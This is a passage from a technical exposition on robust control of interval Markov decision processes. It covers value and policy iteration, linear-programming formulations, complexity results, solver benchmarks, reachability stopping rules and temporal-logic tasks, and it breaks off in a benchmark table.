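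On route $a$, the lower bounds sum to 0.6 and the budget is 0.4. The crash takes 0.25 and reaches its upper bound of 0.3. Off course takes the remaining 0.15, which brings it to 0.2, and the goal stays at 0.5. On route $b$, the budget is only 0.18. The crash takes 0.08 and off course takes 0.10. The same steps in the opposite order give the best case:

| | Goal | Off course | Crash | Probability of success |
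|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, off course | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst case, route $a$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.60$ |
| Worst case, route $b$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ |
| Best case, off course | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best case, route $a$ | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | $0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.94$ |
| Best case, route $b$ | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.02 | $0.7 + 0.28 \times 0.8 = 0.924$ |

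The robust controller flies route $b$, although route $a$ is better under the point estimates (0.865 versus 0.845). The optimistic controller flies route $a$. Route $b$ is two percentage points worse than route $a$ if the point estimates are right, but fifteen points better in the worst case.

Route $b$ thus meets a required success probability of 0.7. Neither route is guaranteed to meet 0.8, and neither can meet 0.95.

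Route $a$ has the lower worst case because the operator knows less about it. If further test flights raised the lower bound on its chance of reaching the goal from 0.5 to 0.725, with the other intervals unchanged, its worst case would also be 0.75.

Solving the inner problem exactly gives a tighter bound than simply multiplying each value by its lower probability bound and adding the results. The simpler method is also safe, but for route $a$ it gives $0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.525$, which is lower than any valid distribution allows because the lower probability bounds sum to only 0.6.

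### Robust value iteration

The drone never returns to a state, so it was enough to work backwards from the end. In most models the system can revisit states, and the value of each state then depends on values that are still unknown. Dean and colleagues observed that the rank order of those values alone determines a worst MDP. The order is unknown too, so their algorithm selects an MDP using the order of the current estimates, performs one step of ordinary value iteration on it, re-sorts and repeats.

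In terms of the equation, robust value iteration starts from any guess $V_0$ and computes

$$V_{k+1}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a \in A}\; \min_{p \in \Delta(s,a)} \sum_{s' \in S} p(s')\, V_k(s').$$

At the end, the controller takes the maximising action in each state.

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If every estimate is within $d$ of the true value, then every average of the estimates is within $d$ of the same average of the true values. Taking a minimum over distributions or a maximum over actions cannot increase that difference, and the discount multiplies it by $\gamma$. The error therefore at least halves every 7 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and every 69 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$.

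In the two-state system from earlier, state B has a reward of 1, and the probability $p$ of moving from A to B is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8. With all values starting at zero, the first round gives 0 for A and 1 for B. B now ranks above A, so nature selects $p = 0.2$, and the next two rounds give (0.18, 1) and (0.31, 1.16). This order never changes, so the algorithm is ordinary value iteration on one fixed MDP from then on. It comes within 0.01 of the true worst-case values, 1.53 and 2.37, after at most 52 rounds.

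Buchholz, Dohndorf and Scheftelowitsch, in *Analysis of Markov Decision Processes under Parameter Uncertainty Online Companion*, stop iterating once no value changes by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$ in a round, which makes the controller optimal to within $\epsilon$. This kind of test is unreliable without a discount. Their version also allows intervals for the rewards, which add no difficulty because the worst case uses the lower end of each interval and the best case uses the upper end.

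If the task has a deadline of $K$ steps, $K$ rounds give the exact answer under dynamic uncertainty. The best action may then depend on how many steps remain, so *IntervalMDP.jl* returns a table with one action for each state and time step.

Monir and Soudjani (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions*, note that finding both ends of a controller's range of possible values requires running the iteration twice, once with a minimum and once with a maximum. They study problems with several objectives, such as speed and battery wear, where the usual approach is to compute the whole curve of possible trade-offs. They instead ask for a target value for each objective and search for a controller that brings every objective close to its target.

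### Robust policy iteration

Value iteration approaches the answer gradually. Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced for ordinary MDPs in 1960, instead moves from one complete controller to a better one and reaches the exact optimum in finitely many rounds. Iyengar adapted it to uncertain probabilities. Each round has two steps:

1. Evaluation: compute the worst-case values of the current controller.
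2. Improvement: solve the inner problem for every action using these values, and switch each state to the action with the best result.

The controller is robust when the improvement step changes no state's action. For the drone, suppose the first controller flies route $a$. Evaluation gives 0.60 at the start and 0.5 off course. The improvement step compares 0.60 for route $a$ with 0.75 for route $b$ and switches to route $b$. The next round changes nothing.

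Evaluating a controller in an ordinary MDP means solving one system of linear equations, but in an interval MDP it is an optimisation problem, because nature still has to choose the transition probabilities. Asadi and colleagues use policy iteration for this as well, this time to improve nature's choices. The procedure fixes a distribution for every state, solves the linear equations, re-sorts the states by the resulting values, and updates nature's choices by the sorting method. It repeats these steps until the choices no longer change.

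In the two-state system, suppose nature starts with $p = 0.8$. Solving the equations gives 4.19 for A and 4.77 for B. B ranks higher, so nature switches to $p = 0.2$. Solving again gives 1.53 for A and 2.37 for B. The order hasn't changed, so the evaluation stops, having found the exact values by solving two linear systems.

Buchholz and colleagues describe two variants of policy iteration for interval MDPs. The first updates nature's response until it settles before changing the controller, as above. The second updates nature's response only once per round. This saves work, but the standard proof of convergence no longer applies because it compares exact worst-case values from one round to the next. The second variant also stops as soon as the controller repeats, when nature's response may still be out of date, so anyone who wants a guarantee should evaluate the final controller fully.

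### Why linear programming works for one reading only

A third classical method for ordinary MDPs is linear programming. It minimises the sum of all the values subject to one inequality for each state and action:

$$V(s) \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} P(s,a,s')\, V(s').$$

The smallest values that satisfy all of these inequalities are the optimal ones.

The best case extends this directly. The inequality must now hold for every distribution in $\Delta(s,a)$, since $V(s)$ has to be at least as large as the highest average. That is an infinite family of linear inequalities, but duality, a standard technique in linear programming, turns it into a short list. For each state and action, add variables $\lambda$, $\alpha(s') \ge 0$ and $\beta(s') \ge 0$, and require

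$$V(s) \ge R(s) + \gamma\Big(\lambda + \sum_{s'} \big[\overline P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s') - \underline P(s,a,s')\,\beta(s')\big]\Big), \qquad \lambda + \alpha(s') - \beta(s') = V(s').$$

Everything here is linear in the unknowns, so an ordinary solver can find the best-case values.

In the worst case, $V(s)$ only has to be at least the lowest average, so the inequality must hold for some distribution, not all of them. As Zhong and Ye (2026) explain in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the difficulty is that the distribution $p$ becomes an unknown alongside $V$, and the inequality contains their product.

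Any point between two solutions of a linear program is also a solution, but the robust requirement can violate this property. Suppose nature can send the system from state $x$ to either $y$ or $z$ with any probabilities, and there is no reward at $x$. The requirement is then $V(x) \ge 0.9 \min\{V(y), V(z)\}$. With $V(x) = 0$, it holds when $(V(y), V(z))$ is $(0, 2)$ or $(2, 0)$, but fails at the midpoint $(1, 1)$ because 0 is less than 0.9.

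Reversing the inequality does not help, because it must then hold for all distributions, which duality can handle, but only for some action. The difficulty comes from mixing a maximum over actions with a minimum over distributions. If the controller is fixed, only the minimum over distributions remains, and a linear program of reasonable size can compute the worst-case values.

Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first convex formulation of the full problem in *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (2022), using a smoothed version of the problem and an exponential change of variables. The formulation has a modest number of variables and constraints, but its coefficients are large and it approximates the original problem.

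Zhong and Ye have now found an exact linear program by writing out every round of robust policy iteration as linear constraints. With 500 state-action pairs and $\gamma = 0.9$, their construction covers 14,500 rounds, so running policy iteration itself is easier in practice. The result matters more for theory. It settles whether such a program exists, and any future advance in linear programming would carry over to interval MDPs.

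### How many rounds policy iteration can take

Value iteration quickly gives good approximations, which are enough for a designer who needs a guarantee to three decimal places. Computing the exact robust value is harder. The strongest kind of efficiency guarantee for an exact algorithm is that it is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. The numbers in the calculation must also not grow too long.

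Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration has this property for ordinary MDPs if the discount factor is fixed. The question stayed open for interval MDPs until January 2026, when Asadi and colleagues proved that the property also holds if each state-action pair has an estimated distribution and a single margin $\delta$, and every probability may differ from its estimate by at most $\delta$.

Behzadian, Petrik and Ho claimed a polynomial bound in 2021, citing a theorem about turn-based games. Asadi and colleagues point out that turning an interval MDP into such a game requires one action for every corner of every polytope, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states.

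The proof has one part for the controller, which follows Ye, and one for nature. The gap of an action in a state is the loss in worst-case value from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. If the largest gap among the actions a controller uses is $g$, the controller's total loss at its worst state lies between $g$ and $g/(1-\gamma)$. Each round of policy iteration multiplies this loss by at most $\gamma$. After enough rounds the loss is below $g$, so the controller no longer uses the action with gap $g$ and never will again.

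Each such block of rounds therefore permanently eliminates one action. In Zhong and Ye's version of the argument, a block is 29 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$. A model with 100 states and five actions per state has at most 400 actions to eliminate, so policy iteration needs at most 11,600 rounds.

This argument fails for nature, which has too many options to eliminate one at a time. Asadi and colleagues instead use the form of the distributions that the sorting method produces. Each next state's probability is $\delta$ above its estimate, $\delta$ below it, 0 or 1, with at most one exception. They then track the amounts of probability that nature still has to move from one next state to another to reach its optimal choice, and show that the most important of these amounts must halve within a limited number of rounds.

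A quantity cannot keep halving forever here, because all the amounts are sums and differences of the same few numbers, the estimates and the margins. Asadi and colleagues prove that the sums and differences of $n$ numbers can fall into only on the order of $n \log n$ different scales, where a scale is a range between two successive powers of two. Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger version of the underlying theorem shortly afterwards.

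For a fixed discount factor, evaluating one controller with $n$ states takes at most about $n^4$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues reduced this bound to about $n^3$ in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (May 2026).

The January theorem requires equal margins, so it does not cover the drone's route $a$, where the interval for the goal is 0.4 wide and the interval for a crash is 0.25 wide. Zhong and Ye proved the result for arbitrary intervals in October.

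These bounds are far above the counts seen in practice. In the May paper, Asadi and colleagues ran policy iteration in exact fractions on models with up to 256 states. On four standard benchmarks (a grid world, an inventory problem, a machine-replacement problem and randomly generated MDPs), the number of controller updates stayed in the low double digits even at the largest size. Only a chain of states designed to be slow needed a number of rounds proportional to its length. The main results use $\gamma = 0.5$, at which a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth of its value, but Asadi and colleagues report similar trends at the other discount factors they tried.

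The theory relies heavily on the discount factor being fixed. In Zhong and Ye's argument, the block of 29 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ grows to 528 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the discount factor is part of the input and may be arbitrarily close to 1, Howard's policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds on ordinary MDPs, and therefore also on interval MDPs. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that this happens even when every action has only one possible outcome. Dantzig's rule, which changes one action at a time, is strongly polynomial on those deterministic problems at any discount factor, so the exponential growth there is due to Howard's algorithm rather than the problems themselves.

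For uncertain models, the problem itself may be hard. Zhong and Ye consider the wider class of models whose uncertainty sets have flat sides. They show that an exact linear program of polynomial size for this class, valid for all discount factors, would also give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, which are two-player games on graphs. Researchers have sought such an algorithm for decades.

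### Average reward

For some systems that run indefinitely, early rewards are worth no more than later ones. For example, a warehouse robot should deliver as many parcels per hour as possible. The natural measure for such systems is the average reward per step over an endless run. For the two-state system, this is the long-run share of time spent in B, $p/(1+p)$, which is about 0.17 in the worst case and 0.44 in the best.

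Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes with Average Reward Criterion*, connected this measure to discounted reward for both readings of the model. Multiplying a discounted value by $1-\gamma$ gives a kind of average per step. When the process starts in A with $p = 0.2$, the result is 0.153 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.165 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and it approaches the true average of 0.167 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

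They also proved that there is a Blackwell optimal controller, which is one that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The choice of discount factor therefore stops mattering once it is high enough. They gave algorithms that converge to the optimal average for both the optimistic and the pessimistic criterion.

Buchholz and colleagues' algorithms use the same sorting step as before. Without a discount, the values grow indefinitely, so the algorithms subtract the value of one reference state from all the others after each round. They stop when every state's value rises by nearly the same amount in a round, and that amount is the average reward.

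### Software and measured speeds

The main general-purpose programs for interval MDPs come from formal verification. Suilen and colleagues name PRISM and Storm, and consider tool support more mature in that field than in AI, even though many of the algorithms came from AI.

*IntervalMDP.jl*, a package for the Julia programming language, was built for speed. Different states can easily be updated in parallel. The sorting method used in each update can also be parallelized, because the formula for $p(s_i)$ above depends on the earlier states only through the sum of their interval widths. A graphics processor can sort in about $(\log n)^2$ parallel steps, compute all the running sums together in a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, and then set every probability at once.

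The developers compared their package with PRISM and with bmdp-tool, an earlier program by one of them, on 35 models from the literature. The models had between a few tens and tens of millions of transitions, and many were abstractions of physical systems. The task was to maximise the worst-case probability of reaching a goal within 200 steps. On the largest model, the computation took:

| Program | Time |
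|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 s |
| PRISM | 1,235 s |
| IntervalMDP.jl, ordinary processor | 372 s |
| IntervalMDP.jl, graphics processor | 30 s |

The package is 41 times as fast as PRISM on this model. Its version for ordinary processors is about 3 times as fast as PRISM. Unlike the older programs, it spreads the work over several processor cores and stores the model in a form that is quicker to read. Using the graphics card adds a further factor of about 12. The tests ran on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and a consumer graphics card, so models of this size do not need a computing cluster. Below roughly 25,000 transitions, the overhead of using the graphics card outweighs the gain. The comparison did not include Storm.

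Memory can become a limit before running time does. The largest model needed 4.88 GB in *IntervalMDP.jl*, 5.38 GB in bmdp-tool and 6.32 GB in PRISM, and graphics cards usually have less memory than their host computers.

All these times are for floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. A worst-case probability of 0.9000001 computed this way is weak evidence that a requirement of at least 0.9 is met. The package can also compute with exact fractions. Asadi and colleagues did this in their experiments, on models with up to 256 states.

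## Reaching goals and satisfying temporal-logic tasks

### Reachability without a discount

The discounted value is the wrong measure for a reach-avoid task. If a controller is certain to reach the goal at step 100, its success probability is 1, but its discounted value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.37. A designer who must show a success probability of at least 0.9 needs the undiscounted value.

Wu and Koutsoukos give each goal state a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0. From a goal state the system moves straight to a terminal state, where it stays and receives no further reward. A run's total reward is therefore 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total is the probability of reaching the goal. The total stays finite without discounting, whereas undiscounted rewards in other problems can add up to infinity on an endless run.

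When $\gamma = 1$, the earlier convergence argument no longer works, because it relies on the discount to shrink the error every round. The error may stay the same forever, and the value equation may have several solutions.

Wu and Koutsoukos prove that value iteration still converges to the right solution if it starts from zero. After $k$ rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps, which never falls as $k$ grows and approaches the probability of ever reaching the goal. They prove this for the best case and state that the worst case is analogous. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves convergence for the worst case as well, for a wider class of uncertainty sets that includes intervals.

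### Why iteration from above can stall

An iteration whose values rise towards the answer gives no bound on the remaining error. A second iteration that falls from 1 can provide a bound, so that both can stop when their values nearly meet. However, this method can fail even in a model with a single decision.

In state $x$, the action "wait" returns to $x$ for certain. The action "try" reaches the goal with a probability in [0.1, 0.3] and otherwise fails for good. The worst-case equation is

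$$V(x) = \max\{\,V(x),\; 0.1\,\}.$$

Starting from 0, the value reaches 0.1 after one round and stays there. Starting from 1, it stays at 1. Every number from 0.1 to 1 solves the equation, and the true worst case is the smallest, 0.1.

The upper value stalls because "wait" always seems to preserve a value of 1, although a controller that waits forever never reaches the goal. A set of states and actions is called an end component if the controller can keep the system inside it forever and can get from any of its states to any other. Here the end component is $x$ with the action "wait". A drone that can circle indefinitely between waypoints is in a larger end component.

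Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, fix the problem by changing the model before the iteration starts. They merge each maximal end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can leave it. In the example, only "try" remains, and the upper value drops to 0.1 in the first round.

Merging the states of a component does not change their values. The controller can reach any of these states from any other with probability 1, so they all have the same value, and staying in the component forever never reaches a goal outside it. After merging, the equation has exactly one solution, and the iterations from below and above both converge to it.

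In Haddad and Monmege's interval MDPs, the controller picks both the actions and the transition probabilities, so their result covers only the best case. Meggendorfer and colleagues extended merging to the worst case, provided that the choice of probabilities cannot add or remove transitions. Under this condition, the controller's actions alone determine whether the system can stay inside a set of states.

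Bahmani and colleagues fix the stall differently, by multiplying the upper value by a factor slightly below 1 in every round and stopping once it is no higher than the lower value. With a factor of 0.99, this takes 230 rounds in the example. The lower value is still a valid guarantee at that point, but the reduced upper value is not a valid upper bound. Moving the factor closer to 1 can make the guarantee arbitrarily tight but takes more rounds.

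### Stopping rules and safety claims

Many programs run only the iteration from below and stop when the values hardly change from one round to the next. Haddad and Monmege built a chain of 21 states on which this goes badly wrong. The system starts in the middle and moves one step left or right with equal probability. After that, each step takes it further out in the same direction with probability 0.5 and back to the middle with probability 0.5. The goal is at the left end and a dead end is at the right, so by symmetry the probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. They compared PRISM's two stopping rules with their own two-sided method, all with a threshold of 0.001:

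| Stopping rule | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, absolute change | 10 | 0.00098 |
| PRISM, relative change | 780 | 0.198 |
| Two-sided bounds | 10,548 | between 0.4995 and 0.5005 |

PRISM reported that the iteration had converged and gave no warning.

If the left end is a goal, 0.00098 is a correct but useless lower bound on the probability of reaching it. If the left end is a crash, a designer would conclude from this number that the system crashes about once in a thousand runs, when it crashes in half of them. Showing that a crash is unlikely requires an upper bound on its probability, which an iteration from below cannot give.

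The repair is slightly different for crashes, because the controller can now succeed by staying in an end component with no crash state. All such components have a crash probability of 0, and Haddad and Monmege merge them into a single state with that value.

The chain also shows that value iteration can be very slow. Reaching the goal takes ten consecutive moves to the left, so the probability of reaching it at any particular step is at most $1/2^{10}$, and within $k$ steps at most $k/2^{10}$. Adding one state at each end roughly doubles the number of rounds needed. This contradicts a theorem of Wu and Koutsoukos, who state that the number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the model. Their argument uses a weighted measure of the error that shrinks by a fixed factor each round, but that factor can be extremely close to 1.

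Haddad and Monmege give a bound that allows for this. For an accuracy of $\epsilon$, their method needs at most

$$I \left\lceil \frac{\log \epsilon}{\log(1-\eta^{I})} \right\rceil$$

rounds on a merged model. Here $\eta$ is the smallest positive transition probability, and $I$ is a number of steps within which every state has some chance of reaching the goal or a dead end, whatever the controller does. For the chain, $\eta = 0.5$ and $I = 10$, which gives about 71,000 rounds, seven times the actual number.

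Chains like this one are rare in practice, and two-sided bounds can usually be computed in a reasonable time. Meggendorfer and colleagues compared their two-sided method with PRISM on four interval models with about 20,000 to 217,000 states. Their method took 0.7 to 2.2 times as long as PRISM, and the results agreed. They also note that neither PRISM nor *IntervalMDP.jl* had a sound stopping rule for interval MDPs at the time, so a designer who needs to certify a crash probability should check which rule a program uses.

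### Tasks in temporal logic

Many robot tasks involve more than one goal. A robot may have to visit places in a certain order, or return to a charger again and again. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, is a formal language for such tasks. Its formulas describe whole runs, including endless ones, with a few operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
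| $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the next step |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some step |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every step |
| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before it |

A reach-avoid task is written $\neg\text{unsafe}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{goal}$. The operators can also be combined. For example, $\mathbf{GF}\,\text{charger}$ means the robot visits the charger infinitely often, and $\mathbf{FG}\,\text{safe}$ means that from some step on it is always in the safe zone.

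Suppose a hospital robot has to collect a sample from the lab and take it to the ward. It must not enter the ward before it has the sample, and once it has the sample it must not return to the lab before delivering it. In LTL, the task is

$$\neg\text{ward}\;\mathbf{U}\;\big(\text{lab} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\neg\text{lab}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{ward})\big).$$

The right action for this robot can depend on whether it already has the sample, which its position does not show. An automaton supplies the missing memory. It is a small machine that changes state according to where the robot goes:

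| Automaton state | After entering the lab | After entering the ward |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$: no sample yet | $q_1$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_1$: carrying the sample | $q_3$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$: task completed | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_3$: task failed | $q_3$ | $q_3$ |

In the hall, the automaton's state does not change. Standard programs translate any LTL formula into an automaton, though the automaton can be much larger than the formula.

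### The product with the interval MDP

The next step is to combine the two models into one, called the product. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of a physical state and an automaton state. If $\delta(q,s')$ is the automaton's next state when the system enters $s'$, the lower bounds are

$$\underline P^{\otimes}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} \underline P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q,s'),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

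and the upper bounds follow the same rule. The product is itself an interval MDP. The robot has completed its task exactly when the product reaches a pair that contains $q_2$, so the temporal-logic task has become a reachability problem. A controller that picks one action for each pair is, from the robot's point of view, a controller with a small memory.

A task such as $\mathbf{GF}\,\text{charger}$ is never finished, so reaching a particular state does not satisfy it. Instead, a run satisfies the task if it visits accepting states of a Büchi automaton infinitely often. If an end component of the product contains an accepting state, the controller can stay in the component and keep returning to that state forever. The controller therefore maximizes the probability of reaching such a component.

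Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012), in *Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications*, turned this procedure into a method for computing robust controllers. Their method builds the product, transforms it into an equivalent model on which undiscounted dynamic programming converges, and solves the inner problem in every update. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case probability takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ times as long as the same computation with exact probabilities.

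*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2018) solves a related problem for systems without a controller. It allows any ω-regular task, a broad class that includes all of LTL. Dutreix and Coogan showed that a single choice of transition probabilities makes the set of non-accepting states in the product as large as possible, so the worst case can be found without searching every combination.

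### Nature's choices in the product

In the product, nature's choice of transition probabilities can also depend on the history recorded in the automaton state. Suppose the hospital robot has a faulty navigation sensor. From the hall, its only action takes it to the lab with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise to the ward. It returns to the hall from either room. It succeeds if it goes to the lab first and to the ward next.

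In the product, the hall appears as two states, $(\text{hall},q_0)$ and $(\text{hall},q_1)$, each with its own intervals, so nature can make the lab unlikely while the robot still needs the sample and make it likely once the robot has the sample. The worst-case success probability is then $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, compared with 0.16 if the sensor's fault does not change.

The earlier two-state system had the same two worst cases for being in B at exactly step 2. There, nature got from the step count the information it gets here from the automaton's state. For a fixed fault, 0.04 is a sound but loose guarantee.

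The best-case probability can be even further off. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský, 2022) gives an example in which a system has to visit states in the order $x, y, x, z$ and repeat this forever. If nature can choose new transition probabilities at every step, it can send the system from $x$ to $y$ and $z$ alternately, so the best-case probability is 1. With any fixed transition probabilities, the system eventually breaks the pattern, so the probability is 0. When the environment is fixed but unknown, a high best-case value for such a task therefore does not show that the task is possible.

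### When nature can remove a transition

So far, the end components of the product have depended only on the controller. If a transition's lower bound is zero, nature can remove the transition by setting its probability to zero, which may change the end components.

In another example from Weininger and colleagues, the guarantee depends on whether a lower bound is zero. From its starting state, the system moves either to a state where it can complete its task or to a second state, from which it may return to the start. Because the lower bound on the probability of returning is zero, in the worst case the system enters the second state with probability 0.5 and never leaves, so the guaranteed probability of success is 0.5. If the lower bound were positive, however small, the system would eventually return and try again, and it would succeed with probability 1.

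Their case study has the same feature. A robot moves on a grid of six cells while a force of unknown strength pulls it towards two hazardous cells. The robot's worst-case probability of reaching a target cell is only 0.1, because its probability of leaving one of the other cells can be zero, which would keep it there forever. If the probability of leaving that cell had any positive lower bound, the worst-case probability of reaching a target would be 0.4.

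This jump exists only because the task has no deadline. If the probability of leaving a cell is one in a million per step, the robot will eventually leave, but only after a million steps on average. For a task that must finish within 200 steps, a lower bound of one in a million is hardly better than zero. A guarantee of eventual success that depends on very small lower bounds may therefore have little practical use.

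Intervals are graph-preserving if every transition either has a lower bound above zero or is impossible. Bahmani and colleagues call models with such intervals stable. Merging end components is safe in stable models but can fail in others, because nature may trap the system in one part of a component but let it leave from another. The component's states then have different values, which one merged state cannot represent.

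Meggendorfer and colleagues found a two-sided method for maximising the probability of reaching a goal that works even when nature can remove transitions. For minimising the probability of a crash, their two-sided method may have to go through every combination of transitions that nature could remove, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. They conjecture that this exhaustive search is avoidable.

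### Two-thirds or one-third

Zero lower bounds cause a further problem for temporal-logic tasks. The usual procedure first finds the states from which the controller can satisfy the task with probability 1, then maximises the probability of reaching one of them. Bahmani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model in which the task is to visit accepting states infinitely often, and the controller can guarantee this with probability 1 only from state $v_4$.

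The controller chooses between two actions in state $v_2$. Action $b$ leads to $v_4$ with probability 1/3 and to a losing state with probability 2/3. After action $a$, nature can send the system back to $v_2$ any number of times. If it does so forever, the system never reaches $v_4$, so the two-step procedure assigns $a$ a value of zero and selects $b$, which guarantees a value of 1/3.

But $v_2$ is an accepting state, so a system that returns to it forever satisfies the task. The system can fail only if nature lets it leave $v_2$ at some point, and it then succeeds with probability at least 2/3. Always playing $a$ therefore guarantees 2/3, twice the value the procedure computes.

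The two-step procedure fails because it counts never reaching $v_4$ as failure. It would be correct if the intervals were graph-preserving, because nature could not then hold the system in $v_2$ forever if the controller tried to leave. When lower bounds are zero, either player may benefit from staying, so the algorithm has to solve the game between them directly.

### Which automata are good enough

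The choice of automaton also depends on the lower bounds. The hospital robot's automaton is deterministic, so each state and input lead to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton can have several next states for the same state and input, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. For many tasks, it is far smaller than a deterministic one. Converting a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with $s$ states into a deterministic one can take on the order of $(s!)^2$ states, which is 14,400 for $s = 5$.

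In a product with a nondeterministic automaton, the controller has to make the automaton's choices as well as its own, without knowing the future. This may lower the probability of acceptance, because a choice that looks right now can turn out wrong later. An automaton is good-for-MDPs if making its choices this way never lowers the probability of acceptance in any ordinary MDP. It is good-for-games if the same holds against an opponent who reacts to the choices, which is a stronger requirement.

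The task $\mathbf{FG}\,\text{safe}$ requires the system to stay in the safe zone forever from some step on. A two-state nondeterministic automaton can check this. The controller chooses when the automaton moves to its second state, and the automaton rejects the run if the system is ever unsafe after that.

Suppose a robot starts in a safe room A and leaves at each step with a probability between 0 and 0.5. Once it leaves, it passes through an unsafe corridor and then stays in a safe room B forever. Every run satisfies the task, since the robot is unsafe for at most one step. In the product, however, nature can keep the robot in A until the controller commits and then let it leave. If the controller never commits, the automaton never accepts. The product's worst-case value is therefore 0, although the true probability of satisfying the task is 1.

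A lower bound of 0.01 on the probability of leaving room A would remove the problem, because the robot would eventually reach B and the controller could wait until then to commit. Bahmani and colleagues prove more generally that good-for-MDP automata give the correct value on every interval MDP with graph-preserving intervals, whereas interval MDPs with zero lower bounds require good-for-games automata. Deterministic automata work in both cases, but they can be very large.

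### How hard the problem is

Bahmani and colleagues separate the qualitative question of whether the controller can satisfy the task with probability 1, or only with probability 0, from the quantitative problem of finding the exact worst-case probability.

With graph-preserving intervals, the qualitative answer depends only on which transitions exist, so an algorithm can pick any distribution within the intervals and analyse the resulting ordinary MDP. The quantitative question reduces to reachability, where nature's choices affect the answer. With zero lower bounds, the product becomes a stochastic parity game, a two-player game with chance moves in which the winner depends on what happens infinitely often.

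| | Graph-preserving intervals | Zero lower bounds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable automata | good-for-MDPs | good-for-games |
| Qualitative question, any nondeterministic Büchi automaton | polynomial in the model, exponential in the automaton | EXPTIME-complete |
| Qualitative question, suitable Büchi automaton already given | polynomial in both | no comparable result |
| Quantitative question | reachability against nature | stochastic parity game |

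EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. If the task is given as an LTL formula, the qualitative question is 2EXPTIME-complete, the equivalent for doubly exponential time. Ordinary MDPs already have the same lower bounds, so these results are less discouraging than they look. The exponential growth in running time comes from the task, and the formulas people write are usually short. The size of the model matters more in practice, since it can have millions of transitions.

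Giving nature one move per corner makes the game exponential in the model too. Bahmani and colleagues give an example with $2k+1$ possible next states and the interval $[\tfrac{1}{2k+2}, \tfrac{3}{2k+2}]$ for each. Its polytope has

$$(2k+1)\binom{2k}{k}$$

corners, which is about 3.9 million for 21 next states. The intervals in this example are graph-preserving, so positive lower bounds alone don't keep the game small. An algorithm has to avoid listing the corners, as the sorting method for the inner problem does.

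They prove two upper limits on the difficulty of the quantitative question with zero lower bounds. The first places the problem in UEXPTIME ∩ coUEXPTIME, so both a yes and a no answer to "is the worst-case probability at least $p_0$?" have a unique certificate that a program can check in exponential time. The second applies only to no answers. Nature has an optimal strategy with one fixed choice per state and action of the product, and a certificate that gives this strategy reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP. Checking the certificate takes time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the automaton.

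### Drone and shuttle benchmarks

Bahmani and colleagues implemented two algorithms for graph-preserving intervals. The first is the value iteration with a shrinking upper value. The second is like the policy iteration described earlier, but improves nature's strategy instead of the controller's. Each round uses linear programming to compute the best controller against nature's current choices, then updates those choices by the sorting method.

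In the drone example with two routes, suppose nature starts with the best-case probabilities. The best response is route $a$, with a value of 0.94. Nature then switches to the worst case for both routes, so the best response becomes route $b$ and the value falls to 0.75. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with the robust controller. The procedure always ends because the values never rise between rounds and nature has finitely many corners to choose from. The result is exact in exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, rounding can make the values alternate between nearly identical solutions, so the program stops as soon as their sum no longer decreases.

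They tested both algorithms on two sets of models that approximate physical systems with continuous states. In one, a drone (UAV) must reach a target safely despite disturbances that are not normally distributed. In the other, a space shuttle must follow a planned trajectory under uncertain noise.

| Benchmark | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| UAV | 787 to 2,430 | 0.52 to 14.9 million |
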